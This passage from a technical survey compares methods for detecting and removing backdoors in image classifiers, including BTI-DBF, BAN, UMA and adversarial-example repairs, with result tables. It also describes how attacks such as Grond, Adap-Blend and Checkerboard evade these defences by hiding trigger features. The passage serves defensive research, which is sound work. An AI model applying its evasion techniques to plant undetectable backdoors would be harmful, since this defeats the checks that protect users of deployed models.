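FeatureRE and UNICORN both run a separate optimisation for each candidate label. FeatureRE took an average of 531 seconds on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 8,935 seconds on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, even with K-arm scheduling. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10.

The most consequential assumption is that backdoor features separate cleanly from benign ones. The FeatureRE paper tests this by adding a term to the attacker's training objective that discourages the separation. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The attack still succeeded 93.67% of the time, but the model's clean accuracy fell from 94.34% to 87.36%. The paper concludes that mixing the two kinds of feature reduces clean accuracy. This was only one attempt, and a more careful attacker might lose less accuracy. The Adap-Blend attack, for example,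 blurs the separation by showing the model only a random half of the trigger's pieces during training and using the whole trigger afterwards.

Even a simple attack can lack prominent backdoor features without the attacker trying to hide them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found that the features of a BadNets patch stand out less from benign features than those of WaNet or Input-Aware. In the *BAN* re-tests, FeatureRE and UNICORN both detected fewer backdoors than their original papers reported. A search that depends on a prominent signal in feature space can therefore do worse on an ordinary patch than Neural Cleanse, which looks for the patch itself.

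## Separating benign features before reconstructing the trigger

FeatureRE and UNICORN search for backdoor features directly, although the defender has never seen an image with the true trigger. In BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features, 2024), Xu, Huang and colleagues start with the defender's clean images instead. They find the features that the model needs to classify these images and treat the rest as suspect. They then train a generator to alter images so that mainly the suspect features change, and fine-tune the model on the altered images with correct labels.

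In its original tests, BTI-DBF found triggers that older methods missed, and it took about a minute per model. Later researchers found backdoors, including some simple ones, whose triggers it can't reconstruct.

### Learning which features are benign

As in FeatureRE, A computes the features from an image and B computes the output from them. A mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. In FeatureRE the mask marks the backdoor features, but here a value near 1 marks a benign one. The model's weights stay fixed while the search adjusts m to minimise

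ℓ(y, B(m·A(x))) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·A(x)))

summed over the clean images x with their correct labels y. The first error is small if the model can classify an image from the selected features alone. The search subtracts the second error, so it also prefers masks with which the model fails on the remaining features.

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 from the selected features and 0.05 from the remaining features. The errors are 0.11 and 3.00, and the objective is −2.89. If the model instead gave the correct label a probability of 0.6 from the remaining features, the second error would be 0.51 and the objective −0.41.

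Every mask value starts at zero. The gradient for each value is proportional to the matching feature's activation on the clean images, so a neuron that outputs zero on all of them keeps its mask value of zero and is treated as a suspected backdoor neuron. The trigger feature in the earlier toy model would fall into this group. A backdoor neuron that also responds to clean images is harder to classify, because the search has to learn that it doesn't help with ordinary recognition.

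The objective uses only the correct labels of clean images, with no candidate target label. One search is therefore enough for any number of classes, whereas Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN have to consider each label.

### Training the generator

The generator G is a U-Net that alters clean images, like the one in FeatureRE. With the mask fixed, it learns to minimise

‖m·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖, subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

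The first term keeps the benign features close to those of the original image, and the second pushes the remaining features away from their original values. The limit τ, set to 0.3, keeps the pixel change small. Whenever the generator exceeds this limit, the next training step only reduces the pixel change.

Suppose an image has features (4, 2, 0) and the mask is (1, 1, 0). An altered image with features (4.1, 1.9, 5) has a benign difference of 0.14 and a remaining difference of 5, so its objective is −4.86. Another with features (1, 2, 5) activates the third feature equally but changes the first by 3, so its objective is only −2.

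To find the target label, the defender runs the altered images through the model and takes the label it gives most often.

The formula does not require the model to misclassify G(x). The method assumes that the backdoor features are among the remaining features, and that the trigger is the easiest way for a small pixel change to move them. If the mask is wrong, or if exploiting an ordinary weakness of the model moves those features more easily, the generator will learn something other than the trigger.

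### Fine-tuning in repeated rounds

For the repair, the defender holds the generator fixed and adjusts the model's weights to minimise

ℓ(y, f(x)) + ℓ(y, f(G(x))) + ‖A(x) − A(G(x))‖

The first two terms are the usual errors on clean and stamped images with correct labels. The third pulls together the features of each clean image and its altered copy, so that adding the trigger no longer moves an image in feature space.

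The defender then learns a new mask and trains the generator again on the repaired model, for five rounds in all. Each round spends 20 iterations on the mask, 30 on the generator and 20 on fine-tuning. Xu, Huang and colleagues measured how much the repetition and the mask contribute by removing each in turn. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after repair:

| Attack | Full method | Without repetition | Without the mask |
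|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.36% | 21.54% | 35.08% |
| Blended | 7.92% | 31.79% | 18.58% |
| WaNet | 0.94% | 10.51% | 28.39% |
| Input-Aware | 1.22% | 6.84% | 33.87% |
| BppAttack | 5.02% | 42.31% | 84.44% |

Without repetition, much of the backdoor remains, even for BadNets, so the first generator's images evidently don't fully reproduce the true trigger. Repeating the search finds patterns that still activate the backdoor in the partly repaired model. Similarly, repeated rounds of Neural Cleanse removed nine triggers from a traffic-sign model. The extra rounds of search lower clean accuracy by at most 1.7 points on these attacks.

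Without the mask, the generator is trained to change all features as much as possible, so it is rewarded even for damaging benign ones. The altered images then revealed the correct target label in only 22% to 68% of runs, depending on the attack, compared with at least 98% for the full method.

### Six reconstruction methods compared

Xu, Huang and colleagues compared BTI-DBF with Neural Cleanse, the mask-free search of Tao and colleagues, the topological method of Hu and colleagues, FeatureRE and UNICORN. For each attack, they trained ten CIFAR-10 models with different target labels and ran every method five times on each. They measured how far images with the reconstructed trigger were from images with the true one in feature space, and how often the method identified the target label. This is the share of runs that found the label:

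| Attack | Neural Cleanse | Mask-free | Topological | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 100% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Label-Consistent | 100% | 100% | 94% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 16% | 16% | 28% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 18% | 16% | 24% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

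Guessing would find the right label in 10% of runs, and most of the older methods did little better than that on the last three attacks. The exception was UNICORN, which did better on WaNet.

The distances in feature space are less informative:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | Mask-free | Topological | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.20 | 71.12 | 24.51 | 22.52 | 18.34 | 7.81 |
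| Blended | 6.49 | 3.24 | 5.39 | 33.10 | 2.19 | 1.79 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| WaNet | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Input-Aware | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| BppAttack | 11.75 | 12.31 | 12.24 | 11.79 | 12.38 | 6.38 |

Neural Cleanse had a feature distance of just 0.09 on Input-Aware, but it found the target label in only 18% of runs. A small distance doesn't show that a reconstruction works, because if the true trigger moves the features only slightly, even an unchanged image is close to the triggered one. Xu, Huang and colleagues noticed the mismatch and left it for future work.

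BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds per model, more than three times as fast as the mask-free search, the next fastest method, and more than 20 times as fast as UNICORN.

On traffic signs and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, BTI-DBF found the target label in at least 94% of runs for every attack, but its triggers weren't always the closest. On the ImageNet subset, the mask-free search had a smaller distance than BTI-DBF for both BadNets (0.07 versus 0.24) and Blended (0.15 versus 0.33).

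### Repair results

The repair experiments used 5% of the clean training data and compared BTI-DBF with other repair methods, including I-BAU's adversarial training and FeatureRE's neuron flipping. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success before | After BTI-DBF | After I-BAU | After FeatureRE | Clean accuracy before | After BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 99.88 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 35.42 | 92.82 | 92.00 |
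| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 97.31 | 7.92 | 0.56 | 40.50 | 93.08 | 91.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 99.59 | 0.94 | 2.88 | 0.02 | 94.53 | 90.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 99.41 | 1.22 | 9.63 | 0.39 | 94.07 | 91.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-Consistent | 88.83 | 4.51 | 1.60 | 10.49 | 94.65 | 90.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | BppAttack | 99.99 | 5.02 | 3.97 | 100 | 93.88 | 90.98 |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 100 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 100 | 97.14 | 95.35 |
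| Traffic signs | Blended | 99.97 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 100 | 96.64 | 94.84 |
| Traffic signs | WaNet | 99.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.23 | 97.87 | 95.56 |
| Traffic signs | Input-Aware | 99.81 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 97.22 | 93.64 |
| Traffic signs | BppAttack | 99.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 62.98 | 97.66 | 94.82 |
| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 99.98 | 7.62 | 98.91 | 48.82 | 73.23 | 70.49 |
| ImageNet subset | Blended | 99.99 | 5.42 | 98.41 | 99.99 | 72.38 | 71.11 |
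| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 99.85 | 3.38 | 95.94 | 5.39 | 74.44 | 70.35 |
| ImageNet subset | Input-Aware | 99.76 | 5.52 | 15.22 | 27.48 | 73.76 | 69.93 |
| ImageNet subset | BppAttack | 99.83 | 8.58 | 96.09 | 99.65 | 63.33 | 60.69 |

BTI-DBF brought attack success below 10% in every case and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 4.2 points. On the two small-image datasets, I-BAU removed the backdoors about as well without reconstructing a trigger, though it usually lost more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF's clear advantage was on the ImageNet subset. The figure for the Label-Consistent attack is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 1.11% for the same repair. Xu, Huang and colleagues did not report recovered accuracy.

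Repairing two models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes reduced attack success from 99.63% to 4.16% for BadNets and from 96.13% to 2.84% for WaNet. For a 15×15 patch, which covers about a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image, attack success fell from 100% to 0.86%. Clean accuracy dropped most, from 82.53% to 73.92%, in a face model whose trigger is an ordinary object. Attack success on that model fell from 99.96% to 2.86%.

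### Attacks aimed at the method

Like FeatureRE, BTI-DBF assumes that benign and backdoor features can be separated. Xu, Huang and colleagues tested it on two attacks that undermine this assumption. One was Adap-Blend, which keeps the correct label on some of the stamped training images. BTI-DBF cut Adap-Blend's success rate from 81.46% to 1.85%.

They designed the other attack themselves. The attacker trains a BadNets model, runs the mask search on it, and then fine-tunes the model so that the remaining features also classify clean images correctly. The mask search favors masks whose remaining features fail on clean images, and the fine-tuning is meant to leave no such mask. The repair still reduced attack success from 99.98% to 0.78%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.52% to 91.05%.

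Xu, Huang and colleagues suggest that features are hard to entangle and that the repeated rounds help the defender. But the attacker computed the mask only once, on the original backdoored model, while the defender learned a new one in each round. An attacker who alternated between learning a mask and retraining the model would be a harder test.

### When the mask selects every feature

The mask objective doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the search can satisfy the objective by marking almost every feature as benign. Xu, Liu and colleagues describe this flaw in *BAN*.

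With a mask of all ones, the model classifies clean images as well as usual, so the first error is close to zero. The remaining features are all zeros, so the classifier can do little better than guess. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of ln 10, or about 2.30, so the objective is about −2.3 even though the search has separated nothing. A real separation can reach a lower objective only if the remaining features push the classifier toward a wrong label.

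The next step then fails too, because a mask of all ones makes the second term of the generator's objective zero. The first term requires only that the features stay the same, which the generator can achieve by returning the original image.

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 models with 8,192 features in the last layer before the classifier. The mask values added up to 8,054 for a BadNets model and 8,118 for a Blended one. The remaining features had errors of 2.17 and 2.22, close to the error of random guessing. For BppAttack, the mask values added up to 7,260 and the error was 2.78, which suggests that the remaining features pointed towards a wrong label.

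Their fix adds a penalty, λ·|m|, on the size of the mask. With λ at 0.75, the mask for BadNets shrank to 2,259 and the mask for Blended to 2,085, while the masks for WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack hardly changed. They then tested detection on 20 models for each attack:

| Models | Original BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with the penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25% | 90% | 100% |
| Blended | 0% | 100% | 90% |
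| WaNet | 35% | 90% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No backdoor | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results in the first column differ sharply from those in the original paper, where BTI-DBF found the target label for BadNets and Blended in every run. For triggers, Xu, Huang and colleagues used a 2×2 patch and a random-noise overlay at 10% strength, while Xu, Liu and colleagues used a 3×3 patch and an overlay at 20%.

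The penalty needs careful tuning. In a CIFAR-10 example, the mask summed to 7,898 at λ = 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9, so a small increase in λ takes it from nearly all features to almost none. Even with the right setting, the separation was poor for BadNets because its backdoor features stand out so little. The remaining features had an error of only 0.26 on clean images, so they still classified most of them correctly, which the original objective was meant to prevent.

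### Activating the backdoor with noise on the weights

BAN multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor close to 1 (at most 1.3 on CIFAR-10) instead of generating trigger images. It chooses the factors to make the model as wrong as possible on clean images. In a clean model, the resulting errors are spread over many labels. In a backdoored model, these changes also strengthen the neurons behind the backdoor, so the model assigns the target label to many clean images.

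Using errors alone gave results that varied from run to run, so BAN also learns the penalised mask and passes only the remaining features to the classifier. It flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label. Across three network designs, BAN correctly classified an average of 97.22% of CIFAR-10 models, compared with 86.39% for BTI-DBF with the penalty. It was also faster, taking 56 seconds compared with 77 on CIFAR-10, and 1,133 seconds compared with 5,793 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

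BAN's repair fine-tunes the model to give correct labels to clean images both with and without the noise on its weights. The comparison included a control that the original BTI-DBF experiments lacked, fine-tuning on clean images alone. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after repair:

| Attack | Clean images only | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.81% | 13.12% | 1.97% |
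| Blended | 99.99% | 100.00% | 4.10% |
| WaNet | 1.10% | 4.89% | 0.91% |
| Input-Aware | 0.46% | 1.59% | 1.48% |
| BppAttack | 4.46% | 2.73% | 2.58% |

The control, fine-tuning on clean images, removed the WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack backdoors almost completely, so BTI-DBF's success on them is little evidence that its reconstructed triggers matter. Only the BadNets and Blended backdoors survived the control, so they are the real test of this. BTI-DBF removed most of the BadNets backdoor and none of the Blended one.

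It also lost more clean accuracy on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced clean accuracy from 58–61% to 39–47%, depending on the attack. Fine-tuning on clean images kept accuracy at 51–58%, and BAN kept it at 50–58%.

Xu, Liu and colleagues repaired models only with the original BTI-DBF, so it is unknown whether the mask penalty would have made the repair work against the Blended attack.

### Triggers the generator does not recover

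Blended also defeated a variant of BTI-DBF that leaves the model unchanged. This variant trains a second generator to undo the changes made by the first, then uses it to clean every input before the model classifies it. This can work only if the first generator's trigger resembles the true one. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *REFINE* that BTI-DBF reproduced a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 well but returned a very different pattern for Blended. The table compares attack success after cleaning in their tests and in the original ones.

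| Dataset | Attack | Original test | *REFINE* test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 1.23% | 5.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 1.00% | 61.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 1.60% | 4.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-Consistent | 1.11% | 88.92% |
| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| ImageNet subset | Blended | 1.41% | 97.67% |
| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 0.14% | 92.17% |

The ImageNet subsets differed, with 100 classes in the original test and 50 in the later one. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap. Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that the generator often finds "pseudo-triggers", which exploit the model's ordinary vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. A cleaner trained on these may damage benign features and leave the true trigger in place. Their defence avoids reconstruction by transforming every input and shuffling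 the model's output labels.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler trigger, which lightens and darkens alternate pixels by 10 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs usually have similar values, so the pattern stands out statistically although people can barely see it. Adding it to 20 of the 50,000 training images, all from the target class and with their labels unchanged, made the trigger work on 95.72% of images from other classes.

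BTI-DBF failed to recover this trigger on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class ImageNet subset, even with 5% of the training data as a clean set. The images it altered looked the same as the originals, and the model's predictions on them were spread almost evenly over the classes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the pattern overlaps with image content everywhere, so the method can't isolate it.

That explanation is incomplete, because Xu, Huang and colleagues had repaired a model whose chessboard trigger also covered the whole image, reducing attack success from 100% to zero. However, they planted the trigger the way BadNets does, whereas Checkerboard poisons very few images and keeps their labels. A collapsed mask would also explain why the images did not change, but Yang and colleagues did not report the mask. They tested only the reconstruction, so how well the fine-tuning would have worked is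 unknown.

Other attackers deliberately keep the backdoor from standing out inside the network. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added. In models with common backdoors, a few neurons changed far more than any neuron in a clean model. Their attack, Grond, removes this sign in two ways:

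- Its trigger is a faint adversarial perturbation towards the target class, computed on a separate clean model. It uses features that the network would learn for that class anyway, so the backdoor needs less change to the weights.
- After each training epoch, the attacker looks for channels that are unusually sensitive to their input and resets their weights to the layer's average. Over many epochs, this spreads the backdoor across the network.

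On CIFAR-10, the BTI-DBF repair left Grond's attack success rate at 99.00% when 5% of the training images were poisoned and at 91.83% when 0.5% were. It also failed on AdvDoor and Narcissus, two older attacks with adversarial triggers, leaving their success rates at 100% and 98.11%. When a trigger works through features of the target class itself, there are few distinct backdoor features for a mask to separate from the benign ones.

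The repair did work against other attacks that hide in feature space, reducing Adap-Blend from 99.67% to 7.09% and SSDT, whose trigger works only on images from one class, from 90.30% to 1.40%. The Grond paper gives the same BTI-DBF figures as *BAN* for BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack. Four of the five *BAN* researchers co-wrote it, so the matching figures are not an independent test.

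### Making the model forget a class before the search

Natural features of the target class also cause problems for Neural Cleanse and similar searches, because a patch that copies one, like the dog's nose behind some of K-arm's false alarms, may be as small as the reconstruction of a complicated trigger. *UMA* (Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) therefore makes the model unlearn ordinary frog features before searching for a frog trigger. A patch that relies on those features should then fail or need to be larger, while a backdoor should still work.

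For each class k, they fine-tune a copy of the model, M', to minimise

[sum over images of class k of |M'ₖ(x) − lₖ|] + [sum over other images of ℓ(y, M'(x)) + β·‖M'(x) − M(x)‖]

Here M(x) is the original model's list of scores for an image, and M'ₖ(x) is the copy's score for class k. The number lₖ is the average score that the original model gives class k on images of other classes. If real frogs score 12 for "frog" and other animals score −1 on average, the training pushes the frogs' score down to −1 but no further. Pushing it lower could also destroy the path from the trigger to the label. The second sum keeps the copy accurate on other classes and its scores close to the original model's. To protect the backdoor further, Zhao and colleagues freeze the first 40% to 50% of the layers.

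The method then searches for a mask and pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, but adjusts the size penalty to keep the patch's success rate between 60% and 90%. Forgetting a class weakens some backdoors, so a threshold of 99% could miss them. An outlier test compares the classes' ratios of success rate to mask size.

The last step guards against frog features that the model failed to forget. Zhao and colleagues quickly train a rough model from scratch on the clean set and try each patch on it. A patch that works on this model at least 30% of the time probably exploits a natural feature, because the model has no backdoor.

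They tested the method on 1,000 models from a 2022 competition, half of which had backdoors designed to resemble clean models closely. UMA reached an average AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for Neural Cleanse and 0.50 for K-arm. They then trained models with five kinds of trigger, including a large patch, a reflection laid over the image and a composite trigger that mixes features of existing classes. These are the AUC values on CIFAR-10 with and without parts of the method:

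| Trigger | Full method | Without the new-model check | Without the check or the forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Composite | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Reflection | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Colour filter | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Frequency pattern | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Detection depended on forgetting for every trigger except the colour filter, which the search detected well without it. The check on the new model mainly reduced false alarms, from 24% of clean models to 6.4%.

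UMA processes every class separately, but it took 195 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 800 for Neural Cleanse. Zhao and colleagues used the patches only for detection. A patch found on a model that has forgotten a class might be a better training image for unlearning, since it relies less on ordinary features, but they did not test this.

RNP, a repair that Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, also starts by making the model unlearn the clean data. It then restores the model's ordinary performance in a way that exposes the backdoor neurons, and prunes them. In the Grond paper's CIFAR-10 tests, RNP cut attack success to below 15% for eight of twelve existing attacks, including BadNets at 13.82% and WaNet at 3.17%. It left Blended at 57.98%, Narcissus at 94.59% and Grond at about 85% or more. These figures measure pruning, so they don't show whether a trigger search would work better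 on RNP's unlearned model.

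## Adversarial examples as stand-ins for the trigger

Some repairs use adversarial examples instead of searching for the trigger. The defender finds a small change to each clean image that makes the backdoored model misclassify it, then fine-tunes the model on the changed images with their correct labels. The defender doesn't need to know the target label or guess the trigger's form, so in principle a backdoor triggered by a warp is no harder to remove than one triggered by a patch.

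These repairs work only if the changes that fool a backdoored model often do so by activating the backdoor. In the earlier toy model, fine-tuning lowered the weight v because the stamped images activated the trigger feature. An adversarial example that activates this feature can therefore replace a reconstructed trigger. If an example instead makes the model mistake a cat for a dog by altering the fur, fine-tuning on it makes the model more robust in general but doesn't change v.

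### Where adversarial examples land

An untargeted attack looks for a perturbation r that maximises

ℓ(y, f(x + r)), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the image's correct label and ε limits the size of the change. The attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack instead minimises the error for one wrong label that the attacker picks in advance.

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran the untargeted attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a clean model, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the other nine labels, about 11% each. A model with a WaNet backdoor gave the target label to more than 40% of the adversarial examples, whichever of the ten labels was the target. The same pattern appeared with the Blended and SIG attacks, on traffic-sign images, and with backdoors that send each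 class to the next one.

They then compared features in the last convolutional layer. For each image they made one adversarial example against a clean model and another against the backdoored model, and measured how far each was from the same image with the true trigger. The backdoored model's examples were closer for every attack. The distance fell from 48.13 to 15.85 for WaNet, from 135.91 to 78.18 for SIG, from 124.22 to 75.09 for Blended and from 40.42 to 28.66 for Input-Aware.

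The researchers suggest that the attack finds the "backdoor neurons" because they offer an easy way to change the network's answer. The distances support this only weakly. Many adversarial examples got the target label, and images that a network assigns to the same label usually have similar features in its last layers, which explains some of the closeness. These examples could have reached the target label through natural features of that class.

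### What the theorem guarantees

Mu and colleagues also prove a result for a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. They assume that the trigger adds the same pattern P to every image and that the model classifies the clean images perfectly, with a margin τ. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, an extended version of the same work, add that the perturbation must be small and that the training images lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The theorem concerns the part of the adversarial perturbation that points along P. As a share of the perturbation's length, this part is at least

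(√2 − 1)·b / √((√2 − 1)²·b² + (b + c)²)

where b is the number of poisoned images times the squared length of P, and c = √2·K/(e^τ + K) for K classes. With ten classes and a margin of 5, c is only 0.09, so b soon dominates. The bound then approaches 0.38.

A share of 0.38 is far above chance, since a random direction among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a share of about 0.02. But the perturbation and the trigger can still be 67.5 degrees apart, so the paper's conclusion that the two are "very similar" is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem also doesn't cover warps, triggers that differ between images, or deep networks. Of the standard attacks, SIG best fits the theorem's description of a trigger.

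### Progressive Backdoor Erasing

With a clean set, the repair takes a single pass:

1. Compute an untargeted adversarial example for every clean image, using the backdoored model.
2. Fine-tune the model on these examples with their correct labels. This removes most of the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy.
3. Fine-tune the model on the original clean images to regain accuracy.

Mu and colleagues also consider a defender who has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which images are poisoned. This defender starts with a random sample and runs the same steps. To sort the data, the defender then runs every training image through both the original and the partly repaired model and compares the two sets of class scores by cosine similarity. A clean image should get similar scores from both. An image of a horse stamped with the trigger might score 8 for "frog" and 1 for "horse" before the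 repair, and 1 for "frog" and 6 for "horse" after it, which gives a similarity of 0.29.

The images with the highest similarity form the next fine-tuning set, and the cycle repeats. Early rounds keep the top 10% or 20% of the training data, and later rounds keep up to 70%. In a test on Blended, the ranking's average precision (1 is perfect) rose from 0.25 to 0.93.

The CIFAR-10 experiments poisoned 10% of the training data and used a clean set of 5%. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

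| Attack | Before repair | Clean images only | Neural Cleanse | Erasing, with clean set | Erasing, without clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 6.53 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 11.30 |
| Blended | 100.00 | 11.31 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| SIG | 98.96 | 4.14 | 1.79 | 1.39 | 1.76 |
| Input-Aware | 99.24 | 8.77 | 99.24 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| WaNet | 99.50 | 12.80 | 99.50 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

Clean accuracy, in per cent:

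| Attack | Before repair | Clean images only | Neural Cleanse | Erasing, with clean set | Erasing, without clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.67 | 85.82 | 93.73 | 94.20 | 94.02 |
| Blended | 94.63 | 87.53 | 93.28 | 93.98 | 93.04 |
| SIG | 94.81 | 87.34 | 92.23 | 93.35 | 93.56 |
| Input-Aware | 94.65 | 94.00 | 94.65 | 93.01 | 93.01 |
| WaNet | 94.15 | 93.42 | 94.15 | 94.32 | 93.67 |

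On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on clean images alone removed most of each backdoor, so the adversarial examples mainly removed the remainder and preserved accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder test, clean fine-tuning left attack success rates of 99.26% for BadNets and 77.45% for WaNet. The adversarial repair cut them to 1.65% and 5.32% and lost at most 0.3 points of clean accuracy.

Two choices make these results look better than a defender could expect. Mu and colleagues set a different perturbation size for each backdoor attack, which requires knowing the attack, and their paper doesn't give the sizes. They also didn't report recovered accuracy.

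Without a clean set, BadNets kept the highest attack success because the sorting misses some poisoned images, and a few are enough to teach the model a patch. Niu and colleagues later gave the method only a random tenth of the poisoned training data. BadNets' attack success fell to 3.41%, but clean accuracy dropped to 87.91%. Their improved version averages the repaired models from successive rounds, adds a second filter for poisoned images, and uses the images it catches to train the model away from the attacker's labels. This version cut BadNets' attack success to 1.44% and kept clean accuracy at 93.34%.

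### A measurement that points the other way

Abad and colleagues ran the same kind of untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 models with BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors. The backdoor's target label was among the least common wrong predictions. The WaNet model assigned it to only 1.03% of the adversarial examples.

Targeted attacks aimed at the same label often succeeded. The table gives their success rates on ResNet-18 networks. The limit is the largest change allowed to any colour value, out of 255 levels.

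| Dataset | Limit | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98.18% | 96.99% | 99.07% | 22.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 99.89% | 99.67% | 100.0% | 93.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.19% | 72.90% | 83.05% | 7.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 98.37% | 95.48% | 99.17% | 82.09% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 34.49% | 91.50% | 50.56% | 10.70% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 32 | 93.20% | 98.08% | 96.36% | 68.80% |

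These figures don't prove that the attacks used the backdoor, because Abad and colleagues give no matching figures for their clean models. They acknowledge that a targeted attack may reach the label without using the backdoor.

The two groups' CIFAR-10 experiments differed in several ways:

| | Mu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet |
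| Clean accuracy | 94–95% | About 79% |
| Success of the true trigger | 99–100% | 60% (WaNet) to 97% (BadNets) |
| Perturbation | Set separately for each attack | At most 8 levels, in 20 steps |
| Untargeted examples given the target label | More than 40% | 1.03% for WaNet |

Perturbation size is one possible explanation. Abad and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest class boundary, which for most images does not lead to the backdoor region. They also moved the features of clean images along the direction in which the BadNets trigger shifts them. The target class's average probability rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance. A larger perturbation can move the features that far, but a small one may not. If Mu and colleagues chose the sizes that made their repair work best, they may also have chosen the sizes at which adversarial examples reach the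 backdoor.

The models' accuracy could also matter. A network with 79% accuracy already confuses many images with a similar class, so an adversarial attack can easily cause a wrong answer without using the backdoor. This is harder in a network with 94% accuracy. A weakly learned backdoor would also attract fewer adversarial examples, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Abad and colleagues' BadNets trigger worked 97% of the time and the attack still avoided its target label. How the perturbation is measured is a less likely cause, because Niu and colleagues found that adversarial examples concentrated on the target label under two measures of size and with two attack algorithms.

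Neither group changed these factors one at a time, so the conflict is unresolved. It matters for the repair because adversarial examples that avoid the target label are poor substitutes for the trigger. Before fine-tuning, a defender can at least count how many adversarial examples get each wrong label. If one label dominates, that suggests a backdoor, but Abad and colleagues' results mean that an even spread doesn't rule out a backdoor.

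### Keeping only the examples that both models share

Ordinary adversarial training makes the model resist every small perturbation, although the defender wants to remove only one weakness. Wei and colleagues developed Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) to concentrate the training on perturbations that could matter for the backdoor. They keep a frozen copy of the original backdoored model and compare its answers with those of the model under repair. An adversarial example that fools the repaired model falls into one of three types:

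- Both models give the same wrong label.
- The repaired model gives a wrong label, but the original model is correct.
- Both models are wrong, but they give different labels.

Suppose the true trigger makes the original model label a horse as a frog. If the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired model also labels the horse as a frog. If the repaired model labels it as a dog instead, the attack has failed. So for every image on which the trigger originally worked, a surviving backdoor must produce an example that both models give the same wrong label. Wei and colleagues call this a shared adversarial example.

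This gives the bound

backdoor risk ≤ shared risk ≤ adversarial risk

Each risk is a share of the clean images from classes other than the target. Backdoor risk is the share that the true trigger sends to the target label. Adversarial risk is the share for which at least one allowed perturbation fools the repaired model. Shared risk is the share for which at least one allowed perturbation fools both the backdoored and repaired models in the same way, except that on images where the trigger failed from the start, any perturbation that fools the repaired model counts. For example, if the trigger still works on 6 of 100 images, a shared adversarial example might exist for 10 and some adversarial example for 60. Training against the 10 disturbs the model less than training against all 60.

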